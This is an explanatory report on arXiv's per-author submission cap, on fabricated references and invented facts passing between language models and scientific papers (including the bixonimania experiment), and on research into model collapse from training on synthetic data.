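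Boboris said that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast a person could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few who went far beyond it. AI has made that limit unclear. arXiv described the cap as a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. It said many recent submissions were thin or were "salami" papers, in which an author splits one study into several. Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks.

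Submissions to arXiv did not fall after one month of the cap. The server received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%.

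A limit on each person does little to reduce total submissions, which depend mostly on how many people submit. At two papers each, 21,076 people could have submitted everything arXiv received in October. If 500 people had each submitted six papers in September, the cap would have blocked at most 2,000 submissions, about 5% of the month's total. At arXiv's recent rate of growth, submissions from other authors would have made up for that loss within two months.

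Co-authors can also get around the limit by taking turns submitting. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this, and arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same with its customers.

The monthly total is also a poor test of arXiv's cap, which is meant to share moderators' time more fairly and could do so even if submissions kept growing. Rejected papers per author and the time good papers take to appear would be more informative. If Dietterich is right about the small group of authors, both should fall.

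### The case against the cap

Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the number of hours volunteers can spare. Researchers with automated experiments and AI tools, who may now get from one result to the next in days, reach the limit first. Avasthi says the cap also affects others who have done nothing wrong, including a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline. arXiv advises authors with conference deadlines to plan carefully. Several prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output.

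For most of these people the harm is small, since a third paper can wait a few weeks or a co-author can submit it. A researcher who works alone can only wait. Because a rejected paper still counts toward the limit of two, that researcher also has a reason to hold back unusual work, which moderators are more likely to reject.

Avasthi also argues more broadly that authors should decide when their work is ready to share, and that a server that decides for them is turning into a journal. arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", but a single figure with its data, or a failed experiment, can save another laboratory months. This argument holds up well for readers who search for a specific result, but it is weaker for people who follow a field by reading each day's new papers, because every small item takes some of their attention.

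Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to check papers. Submissions linked to raw data, code and a record of AI use would go through quickly, and papers without such links would wait for a person to review them. Software could test whether the statistics follow from the data. This would target bad papers more precisely than a cap does, but it suits experimental work best. A theoretical physicist has no raw data to deposit, and few mathematicians supply proofs that a computer can check.

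Sigurðsson had said in July that there are many possible tools, but arXiv has to test each one and build it into a working system, and the tools soon become less useful as AI improves and authors adapt. That makes it risky to rely on software alone, but it also means a stopgap could last a long time. Avasthi notes that arXiv gave no criteria for lifting the cap.

### Narrower subjects, other repositories

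SocArXiv, a much smaller server for the social sciences, has narrowed what it accepts instead of limiting how many papers each author may submit. It now takes only social science and has suspended technical papers on AI. It also requires the submitting author to have an ORCID, a public identifier that links a researcher's work. Its moderators had no tools for sorting papers by subject, so all of them looked at everything, and the narrower range spares them papers they can't judge. SocArXiv still accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before, and rejected a much larger share of submissions than before. Productive social scientists can post freely, but AI researchers have to go elsewhere. arXiv couldn't take this approach because AI researchers are among its main users.

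Some of the work that arXiv turns away can be posted elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, run by the university's library, invites Stanford's computer scientists to deposit the reviews and position papers that arXiv no longer takes without peer review, and immediately gives each one a permanent identifier. That saves arXiv's moderators some work, but readers have to look in more places, and authors at institutions without such a repository have fewer options.

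## Fabricated references and invented facts that pass between papers and chatbots

arXiv can now ban authors for a year over invented references. Researchers can count these references across millions of papers because they are easy to check, but can't do the same for most other errors that language models introduce.

### How a language model invents a paper

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A model without a search tool can't look up papers, so if a user asks for a study of blue light and skin colour, it writes the reference as it writes any other sentence, by choosing words that often follow the ones before. It produces a common surname, a recent year, a title in the field's usual vocabulary, a suitable journal and some page numbers. When thousands of papers cite a famous work, the most likely words usually form the real reference. Few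 texts mention an obscure study, so the model tends to fill the gaps with details typical of the field.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references, depending on the model and the date. The paper's own data fit the explanation above. When the names on an invented reference matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than researchers named on comparable genuine references, and prolific authors' names appear most often in training text. Some invented names are placeholders. A reader who commented on a Retraction Watch article found more than 300 suspicious papers by searching for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

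Web search has not ended fabricated references. Their steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is tools that search the web and assemble reference lists automatically. An author who receives 30 references from such a tool, 28 of them real, may check a few and trust the rest.

### One paper in 277

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit published as a research letter in The Lancet in May 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026), the team scanned 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Of their 125.6 million references, the team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists.

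A real reference can fail a search because the citing author shortened the title or made a typing error. Topaz's team therefore used four databases (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) and an AI system that separated badly formatted references from invented ones. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). That is about one reference in 24,000.

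Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. News reports of a twelvefold rise probably refer to the share of references that were fabricated, since the share of papers rose about tenfold.

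These rates are probably far too low. Topaz's team checked its AI system on 500 records, but according to Practical Neurology this check estimated how many of the system's flags were correct, not how many fabrications it missed. A bigger gap is that the team left out the 23% of references without an identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so a fake reference can have one only by mistake, for example when a publisher's software matches it to the wrong article. The reader who searched for J. Doe argued that the most blatant fakes are therefore among the references left out.

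### Counting the excess

Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, produced a much larger number. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in a random tenth of recent PubMed Central articles. Software looked for each reference's title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources, and the software re-extracted the remaining titles more carefully. That left 1.54% unmatched, which the team searched for on Google Scholar.

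Some genuine references still had no match, so the team did not count every unmatched reference as fake. It compared the unmatched rate with the rate before language models came into wide use. Suppose authors on one server cite a million works a month, and 10,000 a month had no match in 2021 because of errors and obscure sources. If 13,000 a month have no match in 2025, the method attributes the extra 3,000 to language models but does not identify which references they are. The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

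| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data ended in August. On the assumption that the trend continued to December, the team arrived at 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

The estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more works that the databases don't cover. But the unmatched rate was stable until late 2022, and the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models. The estimate may instead be too low, because the team accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and so would have missed a fake that enough authors had copied. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations in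 other papers.

Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz's team confirmed in more than three years. Topaz's figure is best read as a minimum count of individual cases, and Zhao's as a rough estimate of the whole problem.

### What a fake reference reveals about a paper

A fabricated reference shows that no author looked up that work, but it is much weaker evidence about the experiment or the conclusions. In Topaz's sample, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. One paper, however, had 18 apparent fabrications among 30 references. The audit could not determine causes, which might include paper mills and deliberate misconduct as well as carelessness.

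Zhao's data show the same pattern. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.018 points. On SSRN, the share with no match for at least half rose by about 2 points.

Fabricated references are a greater worry in review articles, which rely on their references for evidence because they have no experiments of their own. Topaz's team found a fabrication rate 57% higher in reviews than in other papers. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the team's audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that support an argument from those that only fill out an introduction.

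A paper may be unsound even if all its references exist, because a language model can cite a real paper for a claim that the paper never makes. Hosseini considers inaccurate and biased citations of real works the bigger problem, and Zhao and colleagues say there is no reliable way yet to detect misused citations.

In the audits of arXiv, senior authors on papers with fake references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. By 2025 the two groups were publishing about the same amount.

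### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Fabricated references pass from models into papers. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have travelled in both directions between models and papers. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard way of imaging small structures.

Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article in Bacteriological Reviews, according to Retraction Watch (2025). The journal printed its articles in two columns, and "vegetative" stood in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that later converted the scanned pages to text read straight across the gap.

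A separate error produced the same words decades later. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found them in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a translator or a translation program probably confused them.

Snoswell and colleagues then tested whether language models had learned the phrase by having several of them continue snippets of the original papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed the snippets with "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, which was in its training data but not GPT-2's or BERT's. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, still produced the phrase.

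New papers containing the phrase appeared more often in the 2020s, and Google Scholar listed about two dozen by early 2025. Some of their authors probably got the phrase from a language model, but nobody has shown this for any particular paper. Most of the papers had authors from Iran, which suggests the phrase came from translation, and authors or paper mills may also have copied it from one another. The first paper to attract attention appeared in 2022, and a Russian chemist reported it on PubPeer that November, the month ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT therefore can't have written it, though older text-generating tools might have.

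That paper matched an advertisement for authorship posted on the messaging service Telegram. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and odd wording. Elsevier at first defended another paper, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used it for cellulose made by bacteria. The publisher later issued a correction.

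The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches 130 million articles every week for known warning signs, now looks for the phrase. Such a program can find only phrases that somebody has already noticed.

### A disease that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how a claim gets from the web into a chatbot. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. The team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

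The team wanted the papers to look credible to software and absurd to anyone who read them. The surviving text of *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser". A specialist would also have noticed that the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and that the participants have skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI. Three of the nine references name bixonimania in their titles, though nobody could have studied it before.

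Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to descriptions of symptoms. But Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when users described symptoms, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions first.

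The accounts give no failure rate for the chatbots, so the experiment shows that the error can happen but not how common it is. It is also uncertain how the claim reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl and training data, but developers normally take months to train and release a model, and these answers came within weeks of the posts. The chatbots more likely found the posts by searching the web while answering. If so, their answers could change when the posts change, which wouldn't happen if they had learned the claim in training.

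The invented disease then appeared in a journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in Cureus, examined 250 patients in India with dark circles under their eyes. It reported that patients with more severe discolouration spent more time looking at screens, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, and cited the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström says this peer-reviewed mention made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but the published accounts include no test of it.

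The journal's editor retracted the article on 30 March 2026 because three references were irrelevant, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the editorial staff no longer trusted the work's accuracy or origin (*Retraction*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026). The authors disagreed. Their observations of the 250 patients did not depend on the preprint, but basing a sentence on a paper with made-up participants suggests that nobody had read that paper. The preprint server withdrew the paper on blue light on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it (*Withdrawn*, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024).

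### Checks before publication

Preprint moderation and journal review catch few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found a fabrication rate 4.5 times as high as in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still got past the moderators. The team also found that when 2,241 bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their fabricated references remained.

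Automatic checks could do much more, because software can look up a title in seconds. Topaz's team wants publishers to run them before peer review. But many genuine references fail a quick search. Zhao's software could not match 4.9% of references at its first attempt, which would be two or three in a biomedical paper that cites about 50 sources. If the true fabrication rate is 0.27%, only about one in 18 of those would be fake. An editor who rejected papers at this stage would mostly penalize people for citing real but obscure sources, such as little-known books.

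Asking the author for a link to each doubtful work is fairer, and takes a few minutes if the work exists. Taylor & Francis returns such papers to their authors and usually rejects them if the doubtful references make up more than a small share. PLOS was still exploring options for a system covering all its journals. But a paper rejected by one journal can be submitted to another. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported on a paper that one journal rejected for fake references and another published with hardly any changes. Checking that references exist would not have prevented the citation of the bixonimania preprint, because the preprint existed.

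### Corrections, retractions and trained models

Editors disagree about what to do with published papers that contain fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argued in The Lancet that a single fabricated reference should lead to retraction, since authors are responsible for everything in their paper and the threat would make them check. Topaz would retract only when the fabricated references are central to the conclusions, and correct the other papers. Topaz's approach seems more proportionate for a paper with sound data and one careless citation, though editors would have to judge thousands of cases individually. At present, editors rarely retract or correct these papers. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers the team had flagged remained uncorrected.

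A retraction puts a notice on the journal's page, where readers and search tools can see it, but doesn't change models already trained on the paper. Each training text slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, and the effects of millions of texts blend together, so there is no separate entry for the paper that an engineer could delete. A developer can block a particular phrase in the model's answers, or connect the model to a search tool that may find the notice. Reliably removing the paper's influence requires retraining the model without it.

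Even then, the developer has to recognise the bad text. Copies that Common Crawl saved before a paper was retracted carry no retraction notice. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles that explain why the phrase is nonsense. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn from fabricated references that current models generated and that now appear in open-access papers. This is a small part of the wider question of what happens when models train on model output.

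Developers could also exclude every paper on a public list of retractions. The Retraction Watch Database, which is now part of Crossref, listed more than 60,000 retractions in June 2025. But this would have removed at most 1.6% of the papers that Topaz's team flagged, because publishers had taken no action on the others.

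## Model collapse: what the experiments and the mathematics show

Developers train new language models partly on text from the web, and earlier models wrote some of that text. If each generation inherits the last one's errors and adds its own, later models could get steadily worse. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for a loss of quality or variety caused by training successive generations of models on synthetic data (data that a model produced).

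Model collapse became widely known in July 2024, when Nature published an experiment with a small language model. The researchers discarded the old training data at every generation, and much of the debate since has been about whether developers do anything similar.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a narrower body of text, a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model each block and had it write the next 64. This produced an imperfect copy of the dataset, the same size as the original, and the next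 generation trained on that copy instead. The team continued to the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

The team scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. Shumailov and colleagues report that training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, and they show the scores of individual generations only in a graph. *Position*, a 2025 critique of research on model collapse by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, describes the graph from a 2023 version of the paper. By that description, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off 12.5 to 50% above the first model's score, which would be about 38 to 51. On either account, the later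 models still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

The models' text looks much worse than these scores suggest. Asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture and contradicted itself on dates. The next one put a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Small models often repeat themselves, so the team tried penalising repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

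In a second version of the experiment, the team kept a random 10% of the original data points at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. The severe result therefore depends on throwing the real data away. It may also depend on the team's use of beam search to generate text, a method that looks for the most probable continuation and so favours ordinary phrasing. The team did not train a language model from scratch. It said larger models would show the same effect, but chose not to test this because of the carbon emissions.

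### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The mechanism is easier to see with a single number than with text. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. A program draws 100 values from this curve, fits a new bell curve to them, discards them, and draws the next 100 from the fitted curve.

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the curve, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the values from their own average. Because 100 values always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, the estimate is too low, on average 99/100 of the true variance. The next generation starts from this narrower curve and loses another 1% on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

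The rarest values decline most. If the variance falls to 37% of its original level and the centre does not move, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the centre falls from 32% to about 10%, and the share more than three original standard deviations away falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

The centre moves, however, because each sample's average misses the previous centre by a small random amount, and these misses accumulate. After 100 generations, the expected squared distance between the centre and its starting point is about 0.63, which equals the variance the curve has lost.

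Statisticians can correct the 1% error by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1 in every generation. The curve still collapses, as a theorem proved in an appendix to *Context Collapse* (2026) explains. The variance in any single run of the loop eventually goes to zero, and the average stays at 1 only because a few runs produce very wide curves. After 100 generations with 100 samples each, the variance in a typical run is about 36% of the original.

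Under the same theorem, collapse is certain if every generation draws the same number of samples, or if the number grows by a fixed amount each time. It doesn't happen if the number grows fast enough, for example by doubling each generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reaches a similar result for a wider class of models, where the error stays bounded if the sample size grows faster than linearly.

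Collapse is also slow when the sample size is large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that a bell curve refitted to n samples loses its spread after roughly n generations. With ten million samples, that means about ten million generations, far more than anyone will train.

### How a rare word disappears

Large samples give much less protection to anything that appears only a few times. Suppose a program learns how often each word occurs in a large corpus, writes a new corpus of the same size by drawing words at those frequencies, and then learns again from the new corpus. A word that occurs once in the original has a 37% chance of not being drawn, however large the corpus is. If it isn't drawn, its learned frequency becomes zero and the program can never write it again.

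The table gives the chance that a word has disappeared, calculated for this program.

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 | Gone after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues proved that a word ten times as common lasts about ten times as long. If the loop ran long enough, a single word would fill the whole corpus. Shumailov and colleagues showed that each word's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original text. In a corpus of a million words, reaching that point would take on the order of a million generations, so only the early losses matter in practice.

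The calculation assumes that the program copies frequencies exactly and that chance is the only source of error. Language models, by contrast, give some probability to words and combinations they have never seen, so a loss need not be final, but they also add errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues note that a model may also be too simple to represent the data, and that training may fail to find the best version of the model. The table is still a fair guide to what is at risk, because a training corpus of trillions of tokens contains many facts that appear only once or twice. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases often concern marginalised groups.

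### Replacing old data or keeping them

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) changed one condition by keeping all the earlier data and adding each generation's output to it.

They analysed the change in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of several inputs. The first model learns its weights from real but noisy examples, so its weights are slightly wrong. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If the new examples replace the old ones, every generation adds an error of the same average size. Because these errors are independent, the average squared error grows by the same amount each time, and the tenth model's is ten times the first model's. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already proved this part.

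If the new examples are added to the old ones, the second batch makes up half of the data, the third a third and the tenth a tenth. The tenth batch therefore shifts the weights by only a tenth as much as it would alone, which adds a hundredth of the first model's squared error. The tenth model's squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, times the first model's. The sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, however many generations follow.

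The table compares these two regimes with two others. In one, developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time. In the other, all the added data are real. The last column follows from the same formula when there are many more examples than inputs.

| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept | Same amount of data, all real |
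|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

In this mathematical setting, keeping the old data prevents collapse, but the hundredth model, trained on a hundred times as much data as the first, still has a larger error. If the extra data had been real, its error would have been a hundredth of the first model's.

The result depends on developers keeping every old example and training on all of them, but it does not depend much on the batches being equal in size. If later batches were larger, the same reasoning would keep the error below twice the first model's, however fast the synthetic data grew. Real training comes fairly close to the assumption that old data is kept and reused, since developers keep old web archives and have used more data over time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, which trained on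 1.4 trillion tokens, then 2 trillion, then 15 trillion. Their analysis is pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out new human writing.

The team also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, the error on the original kind of story rose steadily, and by the eighth generation the text contained invented words such as "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly, as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic. The models declined because of the repeated copying, and the test showed no harm from the original stories being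 machine-written.

The results for image models, trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, were less reassuring. When synthetic data replaced the photographs, the models eventually produced a single face over and over. When synthetic data was added to the photographs, the error still rose, though much more slowly. The pictures still varied in major features such as the sex of the person, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. This is the same loss of rare cases, even though the theory predicts that accumulating data is safe.

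### A fixed training budget

Training on all the accumulated data takes more computing power with each generation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore added a third regime in *Collapse or Thrive?*, in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation adds the same amount of data, then by the tenth generation only a tenth of the pool, and so about a tenth of the sample, is real.

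They compared the three regimes in five settings, including bell curves and small language models. In all five, error under a fixed budget was higher than when models trained on all the accumulated data, and lower than when synthetic data replaced the old data. Under a fixed budget, error grew gradually and usually levelled off, whereas under replacement it typically grew without any visible limit.

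This regime looks worse than real training because it assumes that the budget never grows and that the sample is random, which doesn't favor good data over bad. Developers have so far increased their budgets, and they choose their data for quality. But if machine-written text accumulated much faster than budgets grew, a random sample would contain less real text each year, and developers would depend more on their ability to distinguish real text from machine-written text.

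Kazdan and colleagues found the exact limit of the expected variance when data accumulate and each new bell curve is fitted to all of them. The variance settles at about 98% of the original with 100 samples per generation and at 84% with 10. The share of real data goes to zero in both cases, so a model can remain stable on a corpus that is almost entirely synthetic, provided that the original data stay in it.

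They also repeated the comparison between replacing and accumulating data by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. Over ten generations, the models collapsed when data was replaced but not when it accumulated. These models are much larger than OPT-125m, but the experiment again covers only fine-tuning.

In a separate test, the team trained the smallest Gemma 2 model on mixtures of real and synthetic examples in different proportions. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones improved the model. With more real examples than that, extra synthetic data almost always made it worse, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture with ten times as many real examples. The exact threshold probably applies only to this model and task, but the pattern makes sense because synthetic examples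 fill gaps when data are scarce and mostly add noise otherwise.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) reached a much gloomier result in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that even one synthetic example in a thousand can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This matters because developers spend money on larger training sets expecting better models.

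Their analysis also uses linear regression. In the simplest case, with the noise set to 1, the error is approximately

d/n + p²c²

where d is the number of inputs, n the number of training examples, p the share of the examples that are synthetic, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic answers differ from the true ones. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second does not contain n, so no amount of extra data with the same mixture will reduce it.

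Suppose c² is 1. If a tenth of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.01, and half of the error is permanent when a developer has 100 examples per input. If one example in a thousand is synthetic, the second term is only 0.000001, and the developer would need a million examples per input for half of the error to be permanent. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had about 200 training tokens per parameter. Parameters are only loosely comparable to inputs, but at 200 examples per input the ordinary error would be about 5,000 times the permanent one. The claim about one in a thousand is true in the formula, but the effect may be too small to notice.

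The language-model experiments in the paper do not show a plateau either. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on children's stories, with synthetic shares from 0.1% to 100%. Moderate shares slowed the improvement that came with more text, and the team expected that improvement to stop eventually, or at least to become much slower. In another experiment using only synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion. That fits the theory's prediction that larger models can suffer more, so developers may not be able to compensate for synthetic data by making models larger.

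The result depends on the assumption that synthetic data are wrong by a fixed amount. In the model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, synthetic answers are wrong only because earlier models learned from a limited sample, so a large first dataset makes every later generation accurate. Web text probably contains both kinds of error. A false fact or favourite phrase that many models share behaves like the fixed error. But newer models write better text than older ones, so the average error of new synthetic text should fall, and developers filter out some of the worst text.

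Dohmatob and colleagues tested a remedy in which developers relabel the synthetic examples with the newest model at every round and mix in real ones. This restores the gains from larger training sets, but only if the amount of real data grows at least as fast as the amount of synthetic data and developers know which is which. In the experiments, it also worked less well than training on the real examples alone.

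### Eight meanings of one word

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise compared with training on real data alone, or a rise without limit. Four concern the variety or content of the models' output: variation shrinks to nothing, distinct kinds of data merge or vanish, rare cases vanish, or the models begin to produce data unlike any real data. The eighth defines collapse as a change in how much a model improves with more data.

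Much of the apparent disagreement follows from these choices. In the table of regimes above, keeping the old data avoids collapse if the word means error that grows without limit, but not if it means any rise in error compared with real data, or a failure to gain from more data. In an experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The paper reporting the experiment called that collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents it.

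Schaeffer and colleagues found that the meaning of "collapse" also shifts within the 2023 version of Shumailov's paper. It defines collapse as the loss of rare cases, followed by the merging of distinct ones. But in its bell-curve proof, the error grows without limit because the centre drifts, while the vanishing tails add only a bounded amount. In the language experiment, the error levels off, and the sign of collapse is the strange new text. Someone reading only the definition could easily conclude that the proof and the experiment both demonstrate the loss of rare cases.

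After weighing the studies by how closely their conditions resemble real training, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic forms of model collapse. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat and want more research on the narrowing of variety that they believe is already under way. Their judgement deserves some caution because Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on both papers that found accumulation to be safe, so the three papers are not independent confirmations. Although anyone can check the mathematics, which conditions count as realistic is a matter of opinion.

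### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Developers could also check synthetic data before training on them. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially in their setting unless there is enough real data. They also proved that a model can prevent this by filtering its own output with its internal confidence scores, even if all the training data are synthetic and there is no outside check.

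Such a filter can work only if confidence rises with quality. A filter based on GPT-3's own confidence would probably have let "vegetative electron microscopy" through, and a second model trained on the same archives might have too.

A confidence filter can also speed up the loss of rare cases if it discards unusual cases as errors. In the bell-curve loop, suppose the program discards every value more than two standard deviations from the centre before it fits the next curve. This removes fewer than 5% of the values but cuts the variance by 23% in a single generation. After ten generations, only about 8% of the variance is left, compared with about 90% without the filter. Similarly, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that language models declined faster in the replacement regime when they generated text at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often.

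An outside check avoids this problem where one exists. The proof checker Lean accepts an unusual proof as readily as an ordinary one, so a developer could train on the machine-written proofs it accepts without favouring familiar ones. Most prose has no such check. Dohmatob and colleagues noted that several groups had proposed ways to curate or filter synthetic data, but that rigorous studies of how well these methods work were still lacking.

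### Fresh data and many models

Theorists have paid more attention in 2026 to training on mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) divides earlier research into work on purely synthetic loops, on loops with continued access to real data, and on training sets that mix the two. Most of that research has dealt with purely synthetic loops, which are the least realistic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs by several groups that mixing in clean data limits the damage, so the case for optimism does not rest only on the Stanford papers. The proofs cover linear models, bell curves and some kinds of classifier, all much simpler than a language model.

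Fresh real data limit the drift caused by repeated training but do not remove every error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image-type generators that learn to turn random noise into data step by step. In each round, a fixed share of the training data is fresh, but the training procedure doesn't know which examples those are. A small error from cutting the step-by-step process short is enough to make the models drift away from the real data round by round. As a rough calculation, if each round adds one unit of error and a tenth of the data are fresh, nine tenths of the old error carries over and the total settles at about ten units. If half of the data are fresh, it settles at two.

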